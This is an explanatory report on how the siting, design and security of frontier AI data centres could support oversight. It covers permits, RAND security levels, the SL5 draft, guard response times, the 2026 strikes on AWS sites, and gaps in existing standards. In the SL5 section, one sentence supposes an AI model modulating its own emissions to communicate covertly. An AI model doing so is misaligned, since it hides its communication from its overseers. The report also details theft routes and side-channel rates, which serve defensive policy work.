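# The siting of AI data centres as a means of security, shutdown and inspection

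## What is decided when an AI data centre is sited, and why might it matter for oversight?

An AI data centre is a building, or a cluster of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI models. Siting one means choosing a place for it and securing the permissions and connections it needs there. A developer needs land, public approval to build, environmental permits and a supply of electricity, and a public body or a regulated company can refuse most of these. They use this power today to protect neighbours, air, water and the stability of the grid. A newer question is whether governments could use the same decisions to oversee the companies that build the most capable AI. The answer depends a good deal on what the facility contains and on who makes which decisions while it is being built.

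### Inside a frontier training facility

A frontier training facility is a data centre, or a group of linked buildings, where a company trains the most capable AI models. Most of the money and electricity go into specialised chips, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs. Engineers pack the chips closely into cabinets, called racks, so that they can exchange data quickly. According to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide by the research institute Epoch AI, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so most new sites run liquid through metal plates on the chips and release the heat outdoors through large chillers or cooling towers.

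Pilz and Heim (2023), in *Compute at Scale*, trace a data centre's electricity from the grid through a substation to a central distributor, which feeds the racks, the cooling and the security systems. If the grid fails, batteries take over for the first minutes and diesel generators after that. Some sites also have on-site generation, which can supply the facility without the grid. This equipment is meant to keep the computers running, so it also makes them harder to shut down deliberately.

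A data centre's IT power is the capacity its computing hardware needs. Its total facility power, which includes cooling and other equipment, is typically about 1.3 times as large. The largest known site at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, a running list, gives it 1,246 megawatts (MW) of IT power. Next are a campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon owns and the AI company Anthropic uses (1,037 MW), and one at Abilene, Texas, that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses (824 MW). Only a few weeks earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 at 946 MW. The ranking is less certain than the overall scale, because these figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is wrong by more than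 a factor of 1.4. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Microsoft is building a site of about 2,263 MW in Wisconsin, planned for 2028.

A single data centre can both train AI models and serve their users. In training, thousands of chips work on one calculation for weeks or months and constantly exchange results, so training favours one site with a great deal of power and a very fast internal network. Epoch AI puts the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, at about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learns, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Serving users involves millions of separate requests, which a company can spread over many sites.

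Neither job needs to be done near a city. A signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words. Developers build where they can get electricity. A government could therefore steer facilities towards places that are easier to guard or inspect with little loss of performance. But a developer who dislikes one government's terms can also look elsewhere.

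### A one-gigawatt campus, step by step

Suppose a developer plans a campus in England with 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total facility power, of which roughly 770 MW is IT power. *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), puts the capacity of all the UK's data centres at about 2 gigawatts, so the campus would increase that total by about half.

**Land.** The developer first buys the land or an option to buy it, while the layout, tenant and purpose are all still open. This is a private deal, and the contracts need not mention AI. The buyer may not be an AI company. The applicant for Elsham Tech Park, a real proposal of this size in Lincolnshire, is a company overseen by Greystoke, a planning and infrastructure developer, according to Prolific North's *“Billions of pounds of AI investment” as council approves major data centre*.

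**Planning permission** is public approval to build on land or change its use; in the US, zoning approvals and use permits serve a similar purpose. The local council usually decides, but a developer can opt into the regime for nationally significant infrastructure, under which a government minister decides instead. The developer submits drawings and technical reports, probably including an environmental statement for a project this large. If permission is granted, the decision notice lists planning conditions that the developer must meet.

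Large schemes often get planning permission in two stages. North Lincolnshire Council's *Billions of pounds of AI investment could bring hundreds of skilled jobs* reports that the planning committee gave the Elsham scheme outline permission. The developer must submit more detailed plans before construction can begin, according to Baxtel's *Gigawatt Scale Data Center in North Lincolnshire, UK, Approved*. This second stage is a good time to settle the entrances and building layout.

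A data centre's design can still change after it receives planning permission. Under the government guidance *Flexible options for planning permissions* (2014), a council can approve a change that it considers non-material, normally within 28 days and without public consultation. For a larger change, the developer can apply under section 73 of the planning act to vary or remove conditions. If the application succeeds, it creates a second permission beside the first, and the developer chooses which to use. A fundamental change needs a new application. The developer initiates all of these routes, and a council that left out a condition has no comparably easy way to add it later.

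**Environmental permit.** A campus of this size also needs a permit for its backup generators. The Environment Agency's *Permit with introductory note* (2026) allows Amazon to run 129 standby generators at a campus on the site of the former Didcot A power station in Oxfordshire. It does not cover the computers. Amazon must complete a list of measures before it brings the generators into operation, and may run them for no more than 500 hours a year in emergencies. It must keep records for at least six years and provide permanent access to the chimneys for sampling. If a breach puts human health in immediate danger, Amazon must suspend the generators at once, but the computers could keep running on grid power. The agency took eight months to decide the application. Amazon must give it at least 14 days' notice of later changes that might affect the environment, unless it has already applied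 for approval of them.

The **grid connection** is both the physical link to the electricity network and the agreement that sets its terms. The companies that run the network decide on it, supervised by the energy regulator. Clark and colleagues write that a connection can take years to get. Under a voluntary covenant of October 2026, the government helps "strategic" data centres connect sooner if they meet tests such as those on environmental standards and skills. The agreement sets how much power the site may draw. It can also provide for curtailment, which is an instruction or agreement to draw less power for a time. A developer short of power can offer deep cuts for 1% to 5% of the time in exchange for supply that the network could not otherwise provide. To increase capacity later, the developer usually has to apply again.

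**Construction.** Walls, cable routes and generator yards become expensive to move as they are built, while the choice of tenant stays open much longer. New Carlisle gives a fair idea of the pace. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that contractors began clearing land in February 2024 and that the first seven buildings were running by June 2025, with 398 MW of IT power. It puts the site at 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW in October 2026, at a total cost of about $39 billion.

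**Switching on.** A campus starts up one building at a time. The network company makes the connection live, and the developer must have met any pre-operation conditions. None of the approvals described so far normally depends on what the chips will compute, or for whom, and a company can later switch a building from serving users to training a new model without returning to any of these bodies. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists three companies as users of that one site, but outsiders do not know for certain who uses many of the others. Developers do have to return when they expand a site. In May 2026, a new air permit application was filed for fourteen more buildings at New Carlisle, nearly two years before Epoch AI expects them to run.

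### What oversight might want from a site

A government worried about frontier AI might want training facilities to be physically secure. Anyone who copies the weights of a dangerous model has the model, and no later action at the site can undo that. RAND's most demanding standard, Security Level 5, describes protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the most capable states. A site's security depends partly on the surrounding land, the neighbours and the people who build it. OpenAI's Abilene campus had around 3,000 workers from several organisations on site in July 2025, and Epoch AI points out how hard it is to vet them all.

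Incident shutdown is the ability to stop the facility, or part of it, quickly and reliably. It might be needed if a model acts dangerously during training or an intruder is copying weights. The wiring matters most here, because opening a switch at the substation will not stop a facility that has batteries and a hundred generators.

Inspection access means that people or instruments from outside can check what the operator claims. Such access is still mostly a proposal. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the largest data centres first send auditors regular usage reports, and that inspectors might later visit to check the chips for tampering and confirm that the reports match what they find. Inspectors would need a way in past the operator's own security, and measuring instruments would need connection points on the power and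 network cables, both of which are easier to include in the design than to add to a finished building.

### Why the building stage is attractive

The case for using siting draws on a wider argument about computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, which outsiders can detect and measure, governments can deny access to, and few companies have enough of. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and share. Belfield adds that frontier AI "relies on huge, visible, expensive infrastructure", so regulators could focus on five to ten companies. However, a good part of the industry's concentration lies in the supply of chips, while siting decisions apply to buildings. Siting decisions do have one advantage, because a substation cannot be taken away on a lorry as chips can.

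Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that 86 data centres held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. A national authority could keep a list of that length, but the list would omit more than half of the capacity, which matters if training does not need large sites.

Large facilities are hard to hide. Anyone with satellite images can pick out rows of chillers, and air permits often show the planned size years ahead. New Carlisle, the second largest facility, has no external cooling equipment because Amazon cools it directly with air, but Epoch AI still tracked its growth through roofs, generators and permit filings. Nobody can tell from the images whether the chips inside are training a frontier model or serving customers.

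Regulators also have some time to act. Among the sites in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 gigawatt of total facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, which is long enough to examine a design before anyone trains a model there. But xAI planned to reach 1 gigawatt in 12 months at Colossus 2, and a government that began writing its rules when construction started would probably finish too late.

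The cost of later changes may be the best reason to act early. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for the rest, including buildings, electrical plant and land. Owners replace the chips every few years but keep the shell and power system. A change to either may cost very little at the design stage, but retrofitting it means halting machines worth tens of billions of dollars, which operators have strong reason to resist.

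The whole case assumes, as Belfield states, that progress at the frontier will keep depending on ever larger concentrations of computing power. If developers found much more efficient methods, or could spread training over many ordinary sites, control over the large sites would be far less useful. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that developers can rent capacity in another jurisdiction.

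### Planners and engineers as overseers of AI

A more immediate doubt is whether the bodies that would have to do this work are suited to it. Councils judge the use of land, environmental agencies prevent pollution, and network companies deliver electricity safely. *Planning Data Centres in the UK*, a guide by the law firm Travers Smith, explains that a council first asks whether the proposed use is acceptable in that location, then assesses the scheme against its local plan and national policy. *AI data centres in the UK*, from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, reports a recurring concern that data centres are treated too much like ordinary warehouses, but the concern is about power, water and cooling. Computer Weekly's *Enormous AI growth zone datacentre gets planning approval* describes how campaigners at Elsham attacked the developer's carbon figures, which is the kind of dispute the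 planning system is used to handling.

Central government is hardly better informed. In *Data Centres*, a written answer to Parliament, the housing minister Matthew Pennycook (2026) said that the ministry did not know how many data centres councils had approved since July 2024, because its planning statistics do not count them separately. Without that count, the ministry will not have a list of the data centres that train frontier models.

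A government could supply expertise by making councils consult a specialist body before they decide. Legal authority is harder to supply, because planning law limits what a condition may demand, and the powers in an environmental permit exist to control pollution. The Didcot permit already has the form an AI regulator might want, with measures to complete before start-up, records, access for monitoring and a duty to suspend operations in an emergency. But all of those terms apply to the generators, and a regulator would almost certainly need a new law to write similar terms for the computers.

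## What does protection against state-level attackers require of a site?

A regulator with legal authority over the computers would still have to decide what to require. The two most detailed sets of security recommendations, both voluntary, are RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which defined the five security levels, and a draft standard that the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published in March 2026.

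### The threats and the five security levels

Most work on this subject starts with the theft of model weights. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and studied past attacks to list 38 ways to steal weights. Many are forms of hacking, but others involve the building and the people in it. An intruder may slip past the access controls, or a spy may pick up the faint signals that electronics give off. A foreign service may bribe an employee or get its own agent hired, and an armed group may break in. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

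A saboteur who wants to stop a training run or spoil its result does not need to copy anything, and can attack from outside the fence with drones or missiles. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes data centres as increasingly valuable targets for physical attack, because public agencies have begun to rely on the AI tools hosted there. RAND left sabotage out of its scope, so a facility could reach its top level for protection against theft and still be easy to put out of action.

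Each level assumes a more capable attacker than the one below it and includes all the lower level's measures.

| Level | Attacker the system can probably stop | Physical measures at the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Those of an ordinary cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a log of visitors |
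| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, insiders | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | More guards, a full log of access, no personal devices near the weights, protection against the simplest signal leaks |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | Much heavier guarding, supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections, a completely isolated network |

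The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so a perfect fence does little to protect the weights if an employee can carry them out.

The experts agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The list of SL5 measures is therefore informed opinion, and in 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. A later RAND report extends the levels to research insights, which a secure building protects less well because an engineer can carry an idea out in their head.

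### What the SL5 draft asks for

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft at version 0.1, turns the top security level into requirements for buildings, equipment and staff. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed as individuals, and neither they nor their companies necessarily endorse all of it.

The draft assumes an attack by a state operation comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of the public state of the art. They spend years on the target, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access that the state has developed over decades. The draft mainly concerns a company close to automating its own AI research. A billion dollars is about 2% of the cost of a 1-gigawatt facility, so a state might well find it cheaper to steal such a company's model than to build a competing one.

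An intruder would meet a perimeter fence, then controls on entry to the building, then a controlled area, each giving the guards another chance to notice the intrusion. Inside these barriers is a Red Zone, a hardened area for every system with a network path to the protected information. A Black Zone may be in the same facility but must have no network path to that information.

Red Zones follow a subset of ICD 705, the US directive on rooms and facilities that hold highly classified intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and the openings for pipes, ducts and cables must not weaken it. Builders leave out windows unless safety codes require them, and add sound insulation against eavesdropping. How much of the directive applies depends on whether the operator wants to guard only against theft of weights and encryption keys, or also against sabotage, theft of research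 and misbehaving AI. A data hall needs far more pipes and cables than an office, and Thiergart and colleagues think SL5 may need an updated ICD 705 with additions for AI data centres.

They also give the government's role to the company, whose chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility under the draft. The draft lists it as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the person who signs the certificate works for the company that wants to start training.

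Computers give off radio waves and cause small changes in the power they draw, and a skilled eavesdropper can sometimes recover data from either. The draft therefore requires radio shielding around the Red Zone, dedicated equipment to smooth its power supply, and a ban on wireless devices. It also requires shielded enclosures for racks that process protected models. These must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power, though the draft leaves open whether racks need that much. Another reason it gives for shielding is that an advanced AI model might vary its own emissions to communicate covertly.

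Every entrance and exit of a Red Zone has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops people from following each other in or out. Only people with the highest of the company's five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. If this rule requires staffing each zone around the clock, each needs 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and sickness. The authors doubt that a private company can vet these people well enough without government help.

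The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated sections of a network that has no outside connection. Each enclave must be in a "single physical facility", and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. The draft sets no figure for the limit, but at one megabit per second, a two-terabyte model would take about six months to copy. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted drives.

"Facility" need not mean one building. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, but they seem to expect some enclave traffic between buildings, since they require hardened, alarmed conduits for it. This matters for a campus like New Carlisle, where the computers fill many buildings, because training one model across the campus would be very difficult if each building had to be a separate enclave.

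These measures make a site harder to use day to day. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) lists availability, connectivity, the flow of materials and human presence among the things a designer must trade off against protection. For instance, the SL5 draft bars engineers from writing code interactively inside an enclave and requires every program to be tested and digitally signed before it runs there.

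### What to settle before construction

The draft does not sort its requirements by date, but its construction details make a rough order possible.

| Stage | Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | Space for a fence and controlled areas around the Red Zones | Neighbouring land may not be for sale later |
| Choice of site | Guards close by, or room for a guard post | Distance sets the response time |
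| Design | Unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, with sealed openings | Changes would mean stripping a working data hall |
| Design | Radio shielding and a conditioned power supply | Both run through the structure and the electrical plant |
| Design | Mantraps, and the division into Red and Black Zones | They take floor space and fix the routes for people, power and cooling |
| Design | Protected conduits between buildings | They share trenches with other services |
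| Later, with years of notice | Chips with built-in security features | New chips can bring them, but manufacturers need early instructions |
| Later | Shielded racks, if the floors and cooling allow for them | Racks can arrive with new chips |
| Later | Network encryptors, data limits and signed software | These are equipment and settings |
| Later | Clearances, escorts and the two-person rule | These are staffing rules, though vetting takes time |

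MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* argues that owners could add some protection against leaks to existing buildings if they accepted that some data would still leak slowly. At 5 kilobits per second, leaking a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But the paper is about verifying agreements in data centres that inspectors do not trust, and a slow leak may be less tolerable if the secret is an encryption key, because keys are tiny.

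A planning authority would see some of the items in the first two stages on the developer's drawings, but almost none of the rest. A building with the right walls could still have poorly vetted staff and ordinary chips.

### Why the Task Force wants to start now

Thiergart and colleagues want AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Six months may be enough to tighten the rules on staff and software, but it is too short to rebuild the walls of a data hall or design a chip, so the first draft concentrates on the measures that take longest.

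If a campus took about 16 months from groundbreaking to opening, as New Carlisle did, one due to open at the end of 2028 would break ground in August 2027, and its designers would need the security requirements before then. Chip designers need the requirements even earlier, because security features have to be in the design before manufacturing begins. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation still depends on the host computer's processor, and the commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

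IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* finds that the AI data centres now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Existing commercial standards offer limited help. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* points out that they rarely require enough control of leaked signals outside classified settings.

The case against starting now is that a developer who followed the draft today might pay for the wrong thing, because it leaves open questions about shielding, enclaves and shared cooling. Official work is also at an early stage. A July 2026 workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework for AI data centre security standards. A sensible compromise would be to buy enough land, leave floor space for mantraps and shielding, and lay spare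 conduits. These steps cost little compared with the chips and keep SL5 possible while experts settle the details.

### How close the guards must be

ICD 705 requires guards to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where secret material is in open storage (outside an approved container), and within 15 minutes where it is locked in one. The SL5 draft repeats these times. A computer that is using a model's weights cannot be locked in such a container, so the 5-minute limit seems the appropriate one for a data hall.

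If guards must arrive within five minutes, and it takes one minute to confirm the alarm and send them, they have four minutes to drive. At 50 km/h, they can cover about 3.3 km (50 × 4/60). If they need another minute to pass the gate and reach the right building, the distance falls to 2.5 km. Even the 15-minute standard allows only about 11.7 km after one minute for dispatch. These are distances by road and assume no delays on the way.

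Few developers will find a suitable police station or barracks within 3 km of a rural substation. A remote campus therefore needs its own force, with a guard post on site and enough guards to cover every shift. A large campus may need more than one post, because driving across it can take much of the five minutes. A developer who learns of the need for guard posts after the layout is fixed may have to give up land meant for computers or generators.

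### Secure data centres for running models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) is more optimistic than the 2024 report. It concludes that developers can use proven technology to build SL5 facilities designed for inference (running an already trained model) today. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the most critical components meet their specifications.

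The two reports are compatible because the newer one accepts heavy restrictions on the facility, which has limited connectivity, fixed software and very restricted physical access. RAND recommends such a facility for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that the restrictions rule out many other uses.

Training could hardly work under the same terms, because researchers change the training software often, feed in enormous amounts of data and step in when a run goes wrong. The secure area would also have to hold every chip in the run. An inference facility can be much smaller, since one copy of a model needs only a fraction of the chips that trained it, and the questions and answers that cross its boundary are small. A government that wanted a working example of SL5 could reasonably begin with inference. But a thief who could not get into the inference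 facility could try to steal the weights from the training facility that produced them.

### The 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres

Most of the measures above are meant to catch thieves trying to go unnoticed. The war that began in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, provided an example of an open attack.

On the afternoon of 1 March, objects struck an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*, they caused "sparks and fire", and about 60 services went down. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that AWS then confirmed that drones had hit two of its UAE sites directly and that another had landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power,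 and water from the fire suppression did further harm. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes outages in banking and payments.

AWS divides its cloud regions into availability zones, which are physically separate data centres, so that the others can take over if one is lost to a fire or a power cut. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE at once, which standard recovery plans did not allow for.

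Estimates of the repair time grew. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported an early estimate of at least a day. By 3 March AWS expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). On 30 April the company said recovery would take several months, and Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted.

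Meanwhile, the attacks continued. Tom's Hardware reported multiple hits on the sites in *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Months after the first strikes, cruise missiles hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware in *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

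On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what the company's backup design could withstand. Work on the other two UAE zones was still under way after six months. By then, most customers had recovered in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

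An SL5 building would probably have fared only a little better. Its walls and mantraps are designed to stop intruders and signals, and although the draft names availability as one of its aims, it does not require buildings to withstand explosives. Stronger outer walls might have reduced the damage from the drone that landed near the Bahrain site, and separate power routes and fire suppression zones might have kept the damage from spreading. These measures would have done much less against a cruise missile. The UAE is now considering underground data centres, which would protect the chips, but the outdoor chillers and power lines would need separate protection.

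Keeping spare transformers in a protected store would also make an operator less dependent on deliveries from China, which makes many of the world's generators and transformers. According to a 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, China is likely to slow those deliveries if rivalry over AI grows.

Dispersal over a longer distance did work, at least for data. The same attacker could reach all three zones in one country, but a backup on another continent was safe. AWS's customers could have avoided most of the permanent losses by keeping a copy elsewhere.

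### One site or several

Scattering copies of model weights so that some survive a missile attack makes the weights easier to steal. Each extra copy is another target for thieves, and RAND counts less secure copies among the ways that attackers get around good defences. Its SL3 measures include central, restricted storage for the weights.

The SL5 draft offers a partial solution. It allows enclaves at several facilities if no network connects them directly, so a company could keep an encrypted copy of the model at a second site with the same protection as the first. If the company lost the first site's computers in an attack, it would still have the model, but it could resume training only if it had, or could rent, enough computing capacity elsewhere.

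Spreading the training itself over several sites would protect more of that capacity. It would also multiply the fences, guard forces and cleared staff, and the sites would have to exchange data all the time. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state, even with encryptors from two different suppliers in series. If nobody can, enclaves will have to exchange their larger transfers on physical drives, and the authors accept that this may make distributed training infeasible. They suggest, as speculation, that some kinds of training might manage with one exchange a day. So the rule that protects the weights pushes training towards a single large site, which is also the easiest arrangement for an attacker with missiles to find. (Developers might spread training out for another reason, to stay below a regulatory threshold, but that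 is a question of evasion.)

Remoteness both helps and hurts security. Open land gives guards a clear view and makes strangers conspicuous, and a wide buffer makes eavesdropping harder because radio signals weaken with distance. But a remote campus needs its own guards and probably its own fire crew, and the operator has to persuade enough highly vetted people to live nearby to fill several shifts. Remoteness also does not hide a large site or make it harder for drones to reach.

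The choice of country probably protects a data centre from missiles more than any feature of the building's design. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck Amazon because of its support for the US military, according to Haranas, and the UAE and Bahrain were within range. An American company's training facility in the Gulf would face the same danger. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE, but Tom's Hardware reported in September that there was still no signed lease.

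The host government can also be a threat, and fences and guards offer little protection if it can order the operator to grant access. RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, but warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against organisations on their own soil.

A frontier training facility is usually better off on one compact campus in a trustworthy country that is out of easy range of attack, with its own guards and an encrypted copy of the weights at a second protected site. A company that serves hospitals or banks has good reason to spread its inference over several distant regions, because its customers lose more from an outage than from a stolen copy of the weights. Many large campuses are used for both training and inference. Their owners could keep the most dangerous models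 in a hardened part of the campus and serve the public from ordinary buildings elsewhere, but they would have to plan that separation before construction.

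## Do existing data centre standards provide that protection?

Existing standards provide some of that protection. A site that met all the usual standards would have fences, locks, cameras and visitor logs, and would probably keep out a burglar. None of the standards describes a building that could hold off the state operations in RAND's top two levels.

Some of these standards cover the building and its power and cooling. They include the US Telecommunications Industry Association's ANSI/TIA-942, the Uptime Institute's tiers (the institute is a private certifier), and the European standard EN 50600 with its international version, ISO/IEC 22237. Others cover how an organisation protects information, wherever it is stored. The best known are ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the US government's catalogue of controls, NIST SP 800-53.

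| Standard | Who checks compliance | Attacker it assumes | Where to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSI/TIA-942 | Independent certifiers that TIA audits | None named | Site selection is part of the requirements |
| Uptime tiers | The Uptime Institute itself | None | Not in the tiers; a separate rating of operations considers nearby hazards |
| EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 | Private certifiers, using their own criteria | Whichever one the operator's risk analysis identifies | Criteria for choosing a site, with attention to floods, fires and explosions |
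| ISO/IEC 27001 | Private certification bodies | Whichever one the operator's risk assessment identifies | No rules on location, but the operator must consider local threats |
| SOC 2 | Accountancy firms, which write a report | None named | Nothing |
| NIST SP 800-53 | The federal agency using the system, often with outside assessors | Up to foreign intelligence services, but the baselines depend on the harm a breach would do | An optional control on planning around hazards |

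### What the standards ask of a site

TIA-942 dates from 2005, and its latest revision turned the annex on site selection and building design from advice into a requirement, according to Accuris' *TIA-942 Revision C of Data Center Infrastructure Standard*. TIA says more than 800 data centres in over 60 countries have gone through certification. It bars certifiers from selling consulting to the sites they certify, a sensible rule for any future scheme. TIA is preparing an addendum for AI data centres, but the subjects it has announced are power, cooling, cabling and heavier floors.

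EN 50600 and ISO/IEC 22237 cover physical attack in more detail. TÜV NORD's *ISO/IEC 22237 Data Center Standard*, a guide from a German certification company, explains that the standards set separate protection classes for unauthorised access, intrusion, fire, and environmental events inside and outside the building. The classes for access and intrusion run from 1 to 4. A site must use at least three classes of access protection, and the rooms holding electrical and mechanical plant must be in class 3.

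To protect against intrusion, the barriers must delay someone for longer than it takes to stop them. Suppose that guards arrive five minutes after an alarm, and that the fence, the outer door and the data hall door would delay an intruder for one, two and three minutes. With a sensor on the fence, the guards have six minutes and arrive in time. If the first sensor is on the outer door, they have only five, and the intruder gets through the last door as they arrive. The same calculation would apply at an SL5 site. But the delay depends on the intruder's tools, and the operator decides which intruder to plan for.

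The operator does this through a risk analysis that scores each event from 1 to 4 for probability and for impact. On the example scale in TÜV NORD's guide, the impact score rises from the loss of non-critical services to the loss of a critical service or of life. Copying model weights interrupts no service, so their theft has no obvious place on this scale, while the loss of a backup chiller could score 3. An operator could add theft to the analysis, but nothing in the scale would prompt them to do so.

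ISO/IEC 22237 also has no official evaluation method. Certifiers interpret the standard for themselves, and TÜV NORD warns that the resulting certificates are hard to compare. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells its own criteria as the remedy, but a regulator that relied on these certificates would also have trouble comparing them.

The information security standards are broader and include less detail on physical protection. ISO/IEC 27001 lists 14 physical controls, such as perimeters, entry checks and protected cabling, but an organisation can omit any of them if it can justify doing so. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls meet set criteria, including restricting physical access to facilities. Either can show that a company follows its own rules on physical access, but neither specifies how long a door should resist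 a determined intruder.

SP 800-53 is more specific, with controls covering guards, visitor records, monitoring, leaked electronic signals (PE-19) and the facility's location (PE-23). But NIST leaves the last two out of its baseline for high-impact systems, the most demanding of its three baselines, so a developer can meet it without installing radio shielding or considering where to build.

### Staying on and keeping people out

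Security here means that the wrong people cannot reach the computers, whereas the best-known data centre ratings measure availability, which means that the computers keep running. Under the TIA-942 standard, a Rating 1 site has little or no spare equipment, and a Rating 2 site has some. At Rating 3, engineers can repair any single part of the power, cooling or cabling while the computers run. A Rating 4 site also survives an unplanned failure without anyone stepping in. Elliott points out in *Aligning the AI High Performance Computing infrastructure with the ANSI/TIA-942 Ratings* that the standard covers physical security but focuses mainly on power, cooling and cabling.

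An engineer could carry a frontier model's weights out of a Rating 4 building without switching anything off, and its operator could still report perfect availability for the year.

The two aims can even conflict. Elliott notes that Rating 3 and 4 designs bring in cables from at least two telecoms companies, at points at least 20 metres apart, so that the site stays connected if a digger cuts one of them. But each extra entry point makes another opening in the walls, which the SL5 draft aims to keep as unbroken as possible, and gives data another way out.

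The ratings don't fit AI clusters well. In the racks Elliott describes, each computing unit has one water pipe in and one out, with no room for a spare, and a single twelve-rack design contains 131,000 cable links. Elliott suggests treating the racks as one large computer and applying the ratings only to the supplies that reach it. Operators may not want the highest rating for training, because a run that loses power can resume from its last saved state. A government that asked for Rating 4 hoping to protect model weights would mostly be paying for spare generators and chillers.

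### Two studies of the gap

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) published a gap analysis comparing the needs of a facility that trains frontier models with widely used standards, including NIST's SP 800-53 and Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the control lists of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. Its main conclusion is that these standards work well in the settings they were designed for, which do not include AI training.

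One gap concerns checkpoints, the portable copies of a model that a company saves during training so that it can restart after a failure. FAI finds that existing standards do not adequately cover access to the systems that hold them. Guards who watch only the data hall may therefore leave the checkpoints unprotected.

Most servers contain a small separate processor that lets administrators restart the machine or change its basic software remotely. An attacker who takes control of the management network linking these processors could spread through the whole cluster. FAI recommends isolating this network and treating it as one of the most sensitive parts of the site.

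On leaked signals, the optional status of PE-19 bears out FAI's finding that current standards ask for too little.

FAI assumes a facility with one owner and one tenant, used only for training. This simplifies the analysis, but at large sites such as New Carlisle and Abilene, the AI company does not own the buildings. Someone must also decide whether the landlord or the AI company hires the guards, vets the technicians and is held responsible if there is a theft. FAI accepts that other forms of ownership make the problem much harder.

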